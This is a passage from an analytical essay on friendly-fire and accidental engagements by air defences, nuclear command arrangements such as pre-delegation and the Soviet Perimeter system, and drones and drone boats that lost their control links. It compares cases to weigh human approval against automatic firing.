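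He accepts automatic firing against large salvos of ballistic missiles and warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much.

### Eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

Patriot's record in 2003 is unusual because it includes successes as well as errors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements (18%) were wrong.

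Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one in 20,000. The Board adds that, with some 60 batteries operating, Patriots may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Real targets were so scarce that an error rate near one in a million observations was enough to make nearly a fifth of the shots wrong.

If 2 supposed threats in 11 are misidentifications, the earlier formula for choosing between veto and approval favours the veto rule unless a wrongful attack is more than 4.5 times as harmful as an unanswered threat. A ballistic missile that lands in a crowded camp can kill dozens of people, so this rough calculation favours automatic fire even with Patriot's record. The case is weaker for anti-radiation missiles alone, because the only object that the Patriots engaged as one was the Tornado. This suggests that the Army should have written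 separate permissions for the two threats. However, eleven engagements are a small sample, and they leave out any false tracks that crews rejected.

The Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but still recommended more operator control. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Many training exercises had revealed poor IFF performance, and the Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It also found that a battery could be very much alone on the battlefield, and that data links between air defence systems were far weaker than planners tended to assume.

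### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, a Ukrainian airliner left Tehran for Kyiv about an hour late. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defence crews expected the United States to retaliate. Minutes after take-off, two Iranian missiles struck the airliner, killing all 176 people aboard.

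Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, identifies the weapon as a Tor-M1 belonging to the Revolutionary Guards. A Tor carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. The radar measures an object's direction relative to the vehicle, and the computer uses the vehicle's heading to convert that into a compass direction. This crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, which left an error of 107 degrees.

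Every object would therefore have appeared at the right distance but in the wrong direction. At 10 km, an error of that size shifts an object's apparent position by about 16 km. An airliner leaving the airport could look like an object approaching from another direction. The error did not make the missiles miss, because the launcher guided them by the same radar.

Iran's civil aviation authority, in a report quoted by DW, wrote that the misalignment "initiated a hazard chain". But the misalignment cannot fully explain the mistake, because a misaligned radar still measures height and speed correctly, and an airliner climbing after take-off does not fly much like a cruise missile. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning. If the launcher was already misaligned, they too would have appeared in the wrong place, and anyone comparing the screen with the list of departures could have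 noticed the discrepancy.

When an Iranian air defence operator shot down a Ukrainian passenger plane by mistake, the military had the information that would have corrected him. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) says that the flight plan had gone to the air defence coordination centre and that the military had cleared the flight. According to Iran's investigators, the operator tried to report the aircraft to that centre about 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. He fired about 20 seconds later, and again within about half a minute of the first shot.

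Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, had earlier said that the operator had only ten seconds to decide and that his communications had failed, perhaps because of jamming. The ten seconds may cover only the last stage of the decision. Both accounts come from Iran, whose forces shot down the aircraft.

Iranian procedure barred operators from firing if they had lost contact with the coordination centre. The launcher was fail-safe under this rule, but nothing in the machine enforced it. An operator who expected an American attack might even have taken the loss of contact as a sign that the attack had begun. A technical lock, like those on nuclear warheads, would have saved the airliner, but an enemy could have kept the launcher locked by jamming its communications.

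According to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021), Iran attributed the shootdown to the misaligned radar and the operator's error. Its report gives no information on his training or supervision, or on what anyone else in the military did. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, said that the report "appears incomplete". The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It still held senior officials responsible, partly because they had left the airspace open while expecting an attack. Because civil flights were still departing, most alarms near the airport were bound to be false.

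### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles.

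The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the watch lost track of friendly aircraft. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to American strikes sooner than expected, and commanders sent some of the returning strike jets to hunt drones. Several radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets still in the air were tagged "unknown".

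The sensors were also impaired. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had problems too. The ship's IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working.

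The crew's not knowing about the fault matters more than the fault itself. Suppose a friendly jet answers 99% of IFF queries when the system works and 50% when it is faulty, while an enemy missile never answers. Silence then multiplies the odds that the contact is an enemy by 100 if the system works, but only by 2 if it is faulty. A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working will treat weak evidence as nearly conclusive.

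Someone on the jets' side radioed "Stop shooting at us". The strike group's battle watch captain supervised the engagement and had the authority to halt it, but for almost five minutes he gave no order to do so. By then the Gettysburg had targeted a third F/A-18 but had not fired on it.

The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but said people at several levels could have prevented the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" from the crew, and poor cohesion in the strike group. That summary does not mention faulty equipment, but Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting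 faults in Aegis since the incident.

Months before the investigation came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more technical explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that Aegis will not fire at an aircraft that returns a valid encrypted IFF reply, but that software faults were trapping these replies, along with the jets' position reports, inside the ship's computer. His sources are anonymous, though the investigation also lists problems with IFF and position reports. If he is right, the safeguard was a "fire unless vetoed" rule, and the software faults blocked the veto.

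### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean missile batteries on the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* soon linked the losses to the debate over automated weapons.

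Later reports suggest that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot was responsible. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles by mistake while Iranian drones were crossing the country. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* says that the damage to one of the jets seems to fit an air-to-air attack, but that TWZ could not confirm the report. CENTCOM's wording allows either version, since fighters are part of a country's air defences.

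*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service was listing the three jets as friendly-fire losses in September. The findings of the military investigation do not appear to be public. Nothing established so far shows that automation failed, and if the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a person in its cockpit chose to fire.

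### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Time available | Link fault | Degree of automation | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 minutes from take-off to impact | No contact with the airliner or its controllers | Computer tracked the aircraft; people classified it | Captain authorised the launch |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 60 seconds | Headquarters reachable only through a radio relay; no IFF reply | Computer classified the aircraft as a missile | Crew launched, within their rules |
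| F/A-18, 2003 | Not published | Ambiguous order between headquarters and battery | Computer created a false track and fired in automatic mode | Director ordered launchers to "ready" without meaning to fire |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds, or 10 by an earlier Iranian account | Message to the coordination centre failed | Misaligned launcher showed a false direction | Operator classified the aircraft and fired without permission |
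| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not published; both missiles left within about a minute | Link 16 and IFF unreliable | Combat system displayed incomplete data | Captain decided to fire |

In four of the five cases a person chose to shoot, so a rule requiring human approval of each engagement was already in force, in some form, when most of the victims died. Machines contributed mainly by affecting what that person believed, through a wrong symbol, a wrong direction or a missing reply. The F/A-18 case of 2003 was the only one in which a weapon fired when nobody meant it to, and a badly designed approval step caused that as much as the automation did.

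More time would have helped in the Tornado case, but the Vincennes crew had several minutes and used them to collect evidence for the wrong conclusion. Better communication links look more valuable than more time, because in at least four cases somebody outside the crew knew what the aircraft was. But better links may not be enough. In the Gettysburg case, people on the carrier's side knew whose jets they were and still did not stop the firing in time.

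These comparisons have a serious weakness because inquiries begin only after a crash. Broken IFF sets and missed radio calls may be common on nights when nothing goes wrong, and without a count of those nights nobody can tell how much each fault raises the risk. The Gettysburg investigation records more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023, but not the number of friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone. Near misses mostly go unrecorded. Hawley heard several stories of close calls with Patriot in 1991, none of which led to an inquiry like those of 2003.

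Investigators may also blame the people most directly involved. According to *Machine Failing*, the US Navy first blamed the crew after the destroyer John McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, but later investigations found problems in the navigation software. Iran investigated its own forces, and the US Navy removed names and punishments from the Gettysburg report. The technical facts in these inquiries, such as times, codes and recorded heights, deserve more confidence than their division of blame.

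### Why none of them started a wider war

The Patriots and the Gettysburg hit their own side's aircraft, so the governments involved had no reason to suspect an attack. The Defense Science Board also counts a third friendly-fire incident in 2003, two days after the Tornado was lost, when an American F-16 fired a radar-seeking missile at a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an Iraqi one. Nobody died, and no exchange of fire followed. Patriot crews were on guard against radar-seeking missiles and pilots against air defence radars, so by following their own defensive rules they could look hostile to each other even though they were on the same side.

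The shooting down of Iran Air 655 was more dangerous because American and Iranian forces were already fighting at sea that morning. Iran accused the United States of destroying the airliner deliberately, but it took its case to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice. Iran was exhausted after nearly eight years of war with Iraq and accepted a ceasefire about two weeks after the airliner was shot down. The United States settled the case in 1996 and paid $61.8 million for the victims' families. Some investigators suspected Iran of ordering the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988 as revenge, but nobody has proved it, and a court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the bombing.

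Iran shot down Flight 752 at an even more dangerous moment, but Iran and the United States were already de-escalating. Iran's missile attack on American forces had killed no Americans, and President Trump said the same day that Iran appeared to be standing down. Most of the dead on the flight were Iranians or people with ties to Canada, and the governments that sought redress did so in court.

Restraint therefore had several causes, including luck over who was in the aircraft. The sample also leans towards calm outcomes, because a mistaken shot at an enemy's aircraft may be recorded as an ordinary act of war. If the misaligned Tor had hit an American military aircraft that morning, Iran would have needed to persuade Washington that it was an accident. Iran took three days to admit that it had shot down the airliner, and in 2019 Trump had ordered a strike within a day of losing a drone.

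## Archives: nuclear forces prepared to act without orders

As far as the public record shows, nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon by mistake, so there are no accident reports to study. The evidence comes from declassified orders and from accounts officers gave years later. The orders are reliable evidence of what leaders permitted, but censors have removed long passages. The officers' accounts are less reliable, especially when they make the speaker or a friend look good.

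### Eisenhower's instructions

In February 1956 President Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack wouldn't use every weapon he had. As Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), the United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order from the president to the forces. That April Eisenhower permitted air defence forces to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking American territory.

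Eisenhower approved broader instructions in 1959. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command among those who could fire nuclear weapons. The instructions covered missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, a major attack on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States. Commanders could act only if they lacked the time or means to reach the president, and the permission ended once they could reach him or a successor.

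The response had limits too. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government records declassified, a commander abroad could fire on the forces attacking him, but not automatically on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. Crewed forces, unlike ballistic missiles, could be recalled, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told him to warn them that this might happen before they reached their targets.

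Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself because he feared that commanders might assume authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven of them to read the instructions, and he did not want them to delegate the authority further without his approval. Some did anyway. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the Pentagon on nuclear planning, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Pacific commander had delegated it to his subordinates because Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days. These outages had nothing to do with war, but they met one of the two conditions for firing, so the only remaining condition was the commander's judgement that an attack had begun.

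The instructions also did not distinguish clearly between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany, the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons. Burr says Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it because he did not expect Soviet leaders to risk destroying their own country.

Much of the archival record is still secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* describes a scenario in which Strategic Air Command cannot reach the Joint Chiefs after a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States. Censors deleted the next words, which presumably specify what SAC's commander may then do.

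### What later presidents changed

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this. President Johnson approved an updated version, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964, but during that year's election campaign he denied that commanders had any such authority.

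The Furtherance orders let commanders launch an all-out attack on the "Sino-Soviet" bloc if the Soviet Union struck by surprise, nobody could reach the president or his successors, and nuclear weapons had definitely exploded on American territory. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), a general explained that the bloc meant every country allied with Moscow or Beijing, but not Yugoslavia. The United States would therefore have attacked China in response to a Soviet strike, even though the Chinese and Soviet governments had fallen out. The main war plan already let a president spare either country, but the Furtherance orders did not give commanders that option.

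On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers asked him to change the existing orders. According to the *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), they proposed letting commanders respond against one country instead of both, respond on a limited scale to a small or accidental attack, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the existing orders "dangerous". The military chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

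The mistake lasted at least four years, and Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, cannot tell from the records why nobody had acted sooner. Patriot's mistakes were discovered because crews used the system in war, but nobody ever had to carry out Furtherance, so only someone rereading it could find its faults.

Accounts of the end of pre-delegation differ slightly. Knight-Boyle thinks the last formal authority, which covered low-yield weapons for defending North America, ended in 1992. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, says that President Clinton withdrew pre-delegation in about 1993 and that his defence secretary, William Perry, confirmed this. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, had thought in 1998 that the practice probably continued, according to the Acronym Institute.

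Even after permission to fire without orders was withdrawn, submarine crews who lost contact could physically launch their missiles until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks. Blair says the military still holds the launch codes. Faster forces and better warning had made pre-delegation less useful, and General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

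### 27 October 1962

Soviet officers in two places had to decide without Moscow on the most dangerous day of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In Cuba, air defence crews were tracking an American U-2 spy plane. They had orders to fire only if the Americans attacked. According to accounts Soviet officers gave after the Cold War, General Stepan Grechko could not reach his commander, General Issa Pliyev, and feared that the aircraft was gathering targets for an air strike. He and General Leonid Garbuz ordered a missile launch, which killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

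Moscow told the generals that they had been too hasty. It had also sent Pliyev a new order that day not to use his nuclear weapons without its approval. Soviet leaders were tightening control over these weapons while a conventional missile that local commanders fired on their own initiative nearly widened the crisis.

Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier that if a U-2 was shot down, they would recommend bombing the missile site that fired on it. If Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence was clear, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could order the strike. Kennedy was available and chose to wait, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles. An automatic reprisal would have killed Soviet troops over a shot Khrushchev had not ordered, just as the two leaders were nearing a settlement.

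Meanwhile, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. They dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but the crew apparently never received it. The submarine could not receive radio messages at depth, its batteries were running down, and it carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about.

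Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, said decades later that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky calmed down after talking to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. The submarine then surfaced.

Historians disagree about what happened. Svetlana Savranskaya's *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005) compares Orlov's story with those of other submariners, some of whom doubted that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021) places the order at that moment. The popular version, in which three officers voted and only Arkhipov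 refused, goes beyond what Orlov or Arkhipov described.

It is also uncertain whether the captain had the authority to fire the nuclear torpedo. Written orders allowed its use only on Moscow's command, but some captains remembered an admiral telling them to use it if an attack holed the hull. The accounts do agree that the crew did not fire it, even though they were out of contact and explosives were going off around them.

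### Launching on warning

Under launch on warning, the president orders retaliation while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. The United States could do this from the early 1970s, when its satellites began detecting the heat of missile launches. Blair gives this timeline for an attack by Russian ICBMs:

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real |
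| 4–10 | Officers contact the president and brief him for about a minute |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president decides |
| 17–22 | The Pentagon sends the order and crews check it |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The president has roughly six minutes to decide. The radars independently check the satellites, but they may confirm the attack only after he has started to decide, or even finished. About ten minutes pass before the decision and another ten before the last ICBM leaves. A submarine-launched missile can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, so on this timetable many of the ICBMs would still be in their silos when it landed, even if the president decided instantly.

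Military leaders have long argued that waiting would sacrifice the ICBMs and perhaps the ability to respond at all. According to a 2019 study by a Pentagon think tank, cited by Blair, not waiting has a further advantage, because Russia could not count on a hurried president to respond with restraint. But General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic nuclear forces, said that planners had built a system that drove the president "invariably" towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

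Blair mainly objects that a president might launch because of a false alarm, or answer a limited attack with a massive one. A retired general told him that Jimmy Carter had responded massively to a limited attack in an exercise. Waiting would let officials establish what had happened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that enough American forces would survive to strike back.

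Whether waiting is practical depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Submarines could survive for weeks or months, but Blair thinks NC3 would collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, and cyberattacks are adding to its weaknesses. This is a problem for his argument, since a surviving submarine cannot retaliate without an order. He wants the government to build a command system that can survive and to give up launch on warning. Giving up launch on warning before that system exists means accepting some risk that nobody could order a response. That risk seems worth taking to me only because a launch on a false warning is certain to start a war, while a lost order matters only if deterrence has already failed.

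Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that cutting each side to about 500 warheads on high alert would not make an accidental launch less likely, because Russia's forces would be just as vulnerable to a first strike.

In June 1980 a faulty chip in an American warning computer produced false reports of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains that duty officers at several command centres had two displays, one showing data directly from some of the sensors and one showing a central analysis of data from all of them. The false missiles appeared only in the central analysis, so officers could compare the two displays and see that something was wrong.

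Such checks take time. Blair says that in the two most frightening American false alarms, warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert instead of the three the rules allowed, and lost their jobs for it. In a real attack, those five extra minutes would have used up most of the six minutes available to the president.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Soviet leaders were already nervous when sunlight triggered a false satellite warning of American missiles on 26 September 1983. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) shows that from 1981 the KGB's main task was to detect any preparations for a nuclear strike. By the autumn of 1983, some senior officials feared that NATO would use an exercise as cover for a strike.

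Petrov doubted that an attack would begin with only five missiles, and he also distrusted the satellite system because it was new. He commanded no missiles and had no authority to launch any. His report went to superiors, who would have had to persuade the political leadership, and within about 15 minutes the ground radars would have shown no incoming missiles. The Soviet Union had also designed its command system on the assumption that its leaders might not be able to decide before the first warheads landed, so the country depended less on satellite warning than the United States did.

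Petrov therefore kept frightened leaders from receiving a false report of an attack with his endorsement as the officer on duty. He did not cancel an imminent launch. The story rests largely on what Petrov and his former commander said from the 1990s onward.

### Perimeter

*False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that in the 1960s the Soviet General Staff, the military high command, sent launch orders over the ordinary military communication system. An attack on Moscow could have cut the missile forces off from the General Staff. Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was a backup for that situation.

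David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the Soviet Perimeter system works. Senior leaders switch it on in a crisis. It then monitors for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation. If it detects them, it tests its links to the General Staff. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* explains that the system stays dormant if those links still work. If the links have failed, the decision passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country.

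American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984 without understanding it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, writes that two long-range missiles took off 40 minutes apart. The first was a command rocket that transmitted the launch order to the second.

Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead or cut off. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, replied that the bunker crew was a safeguard without which nothing could launch. Hoffman agrees, and reports that Soviet planners considered a version without people but rejected it as too dangerous. Hoffman's account is not fully independent, because Yarynich was one of his main sources. Pavel Podvig also describes a system that needs people.

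Other insiders gave conflicting accounts. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* covers interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted as the Soviet Union was ending. General Varfolomei Korobushin described a launch that sensors could trigger even if every command centre was gone. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that he had helped design such a system but that the military had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

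Part of the dispute may be over the word "automatic", because once the crew launches the command rockets, the other missiles fire without further human decisions. The better evidence suggests that the bunker has a crew, but no published Soviet document settles the question.

The crew matters because the two technical tests can fail together. If a single warhead exploded in Moscow by accident, it would set off the sensors and silence the General Staff. Perimeter also could not identify who was responsible, the same weakness that Johnson's advisers found in Furtherance. A crew might know that only one explosion had occurred, but with its links cut it might have little information beyond what the sensors provided.

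Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to make leaders more patient. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is plausible, and it explains why Moscow kept the system secret, even though a secret system could not deter the United States. But there is no record of a Soviet leader delaying a launch because Perimeter existed.

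Perimeter probably still operates. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty, and Viktor Yesin, a retired general, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Trump, who announced the next day that he was moving two nuclear submarines. None of these statements shows whether the system still needs a crew. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

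### People following rules

Most of those who acted in these cases were people, but many were following rules that a machine could also follow. The clearest example is Furtherance, under which commanders were to attack both communist powers if certain conditions were met. Because the fault was in the permission, the order would have been just as wrong if a computer had carried it out, and this part of the record applies directly to machines.

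The 1980 false alarm is weaker evidence for human judgement than it first appears, because officers avoided a mistake by comparing two displays, and software could do the same. Petrov's reasoning would be harder to automate, because no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack and programmers therefore have no experience from which to write or test the rules.

Human involvement did not always make things safer. Grechko went beyond his orders because he feared what would come next, whereas a machine that fired only when attacked might have let the U-2 leave Cuba. Training can also remove much of the judgement people are there to provide. Blair and his crewmate practised so often that they could launch scores of missiles within two minutes of an order. Blair thinks launch on warning turns everyone involved into "virtual automatons".

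No one can calculate from these cases how often people would stop a mistaken launch, because if an officer like Petrov had judged wrongly and a nuclear war had followed, the records might not have survived.

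## Field reports: drones and boats that lost contact

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its link usually causes no trouble. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes such losses as routine, with the aircraft normally circling where it is and its operators almost always regaining control soon afterwards. In most cases that become public, the programmed default failed or a weapon attacked without a link.

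### A helicopter near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost contact. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy had programmed the aircraft to return to base if this happened. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* gives a Navy spokesman's estimate that the aircraft was still about 40 miles from the city. After roughly half an hour, the operators switched to another control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter.

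The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and that it abandoned the routine and kept flying. If so, a brief return of the link seems to have cancelled the safe behaviour before the link failed again. In Oktenli's example of the loitering munition, a similar brief return restored permission to attack too early. Continuing the lost-link routine until contact had been steady for some time would have avoided both problems.

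Such a fault is hard to find by testing. If the vulnerable moment lasts one second and a stray command gets through about once a minute, only one lost link in 60 would trigger the fault. The whole Fire Scout fleet had flown little more than 1,000 hours since December 2006.

The helicopter was apparently unarmed and kept transmitting the lost-communications code to air traffic controllers. Even so, ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) reports that the Department of Defense considered sending fighters to shoot it down, as the Navy admitted several weeks later.

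### The Reaper that its owners shot down

The US Air Force shot down one of its own drones after controllers in the United States lost contact with it on 13 September 2009. The drone, an armed MQ-9 Reaper, was on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It was heading for Tajikistan and, according to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace.

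An F-15E fighter fired a missile at the drone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relies on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents, the missile destroyed the engine, and the controller then regained the link and steered the drone into a remote mountainside. The commanders who ordered the shot could not have known that the link was about to return. In Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, an Air Force spokesman says they gave the order only after "exhausting all options" for regaining control.

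A Reaper's crew loads an "emergency mission", instructions that the aircraft follows on its own if the link fails. According to The Register, the 2009 aircraft did not follow its safety protocols. No official explanation appears to be public. Drone Wars UK's *Drone Crash Database* gives the cause as "lost link" and cites only a press report. A lost link explains why the controllers could not turn the aircraft around, but not why it failed to turn around by itself.

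An outdated emergency mission contributed to the crash of a Reaper drone in 2017, according to a U.S. Department of Defense report. The pilot had updated the mission and tried to send it to the aircraft. Before landing, he switched off the modem that connected the aircraft to a second control station. Another Reaper, transmitting at high power on the ground, then drowned out the remaining link, and the aircraft flew the outdated mission. An aircraft that loses contact can only fly the last emergency mission it received, so the crew needs confirmation that an update has arrived before giving up a spare link.

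Lost links account for a minority of drone crashes. The Washington Post's *War zones* counted more than 400 large US military drones that had crashed in major accidents since 2001, from causes including mechanical breakdowns, human error and bad weather. Drone Wars UK lists 53 crashes in several countries' fleets for 2009 and 2010, and attributes eight of them to a lost link. Some entries give no cause, so the true number of lost-link crashes may be higher. The list covers only crashes, so it omits the Fire Scout and other drones that strayed but landed safely.

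### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

On 23 June 2025, during US Navy testing in a California harbour, a support boat was towing a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies. The drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* attributes the accident to human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and external autonomy software. It records that the boat received an "inadvertent command", and The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* reports that a person sent it. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes "a rogue drone" that escaped human control for three minutes. The boat had apparently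 carried out a command sent by mistake, rather than acting against its orders as "rogue" suggests. The accident therefore resembles the Patriot launch of April 2003 more than the Fire Scout incident.

The published accounts include no programmed default for a boat under tow. A simple one would lock the engine until the crew released the towline.

In another test the following month, a drone boat stalled. According to Reuters, which obtained videos, officials were trying to fix a software problem when a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive identified the boats by sight as a Saronic Corsair and a BlackSea boat. It is still unclear why the moving boat failed to avoid the other. Stopping is a sensible response to a fault for a boat on its own, but in a fleet it works only if the other boats can detect and avoid a stationary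 vessel.

### Jamming and the last seconds of an attack

In Ukraine, both armies expect to lose the radio link to a drone during an attack. The pilot of a typical small attack drone steers by watching video from its camera. Jammers are often close to targets, and hills or buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

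With terminal autonomy, the pilot marks a target in the video, and software then tracks it and steers towards it, with or without a link.

Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect. A soldier told the Pulitzer Center about one that flew into a pipe where two enemy soldiers were hiding, which was too low for a radio-controlled drone to reach. But a dirty cable connector can make the pilot lose the video or control of the drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian drones that by early 2026 were using Starlink satellite connections and mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals. Long-range drones also need to protect their navigation. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*, from the Ukrainian outlet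 UNITED24 Media, reports that a drone downed in June 2025 carried both a jam-resistant antenna and an AI processor.

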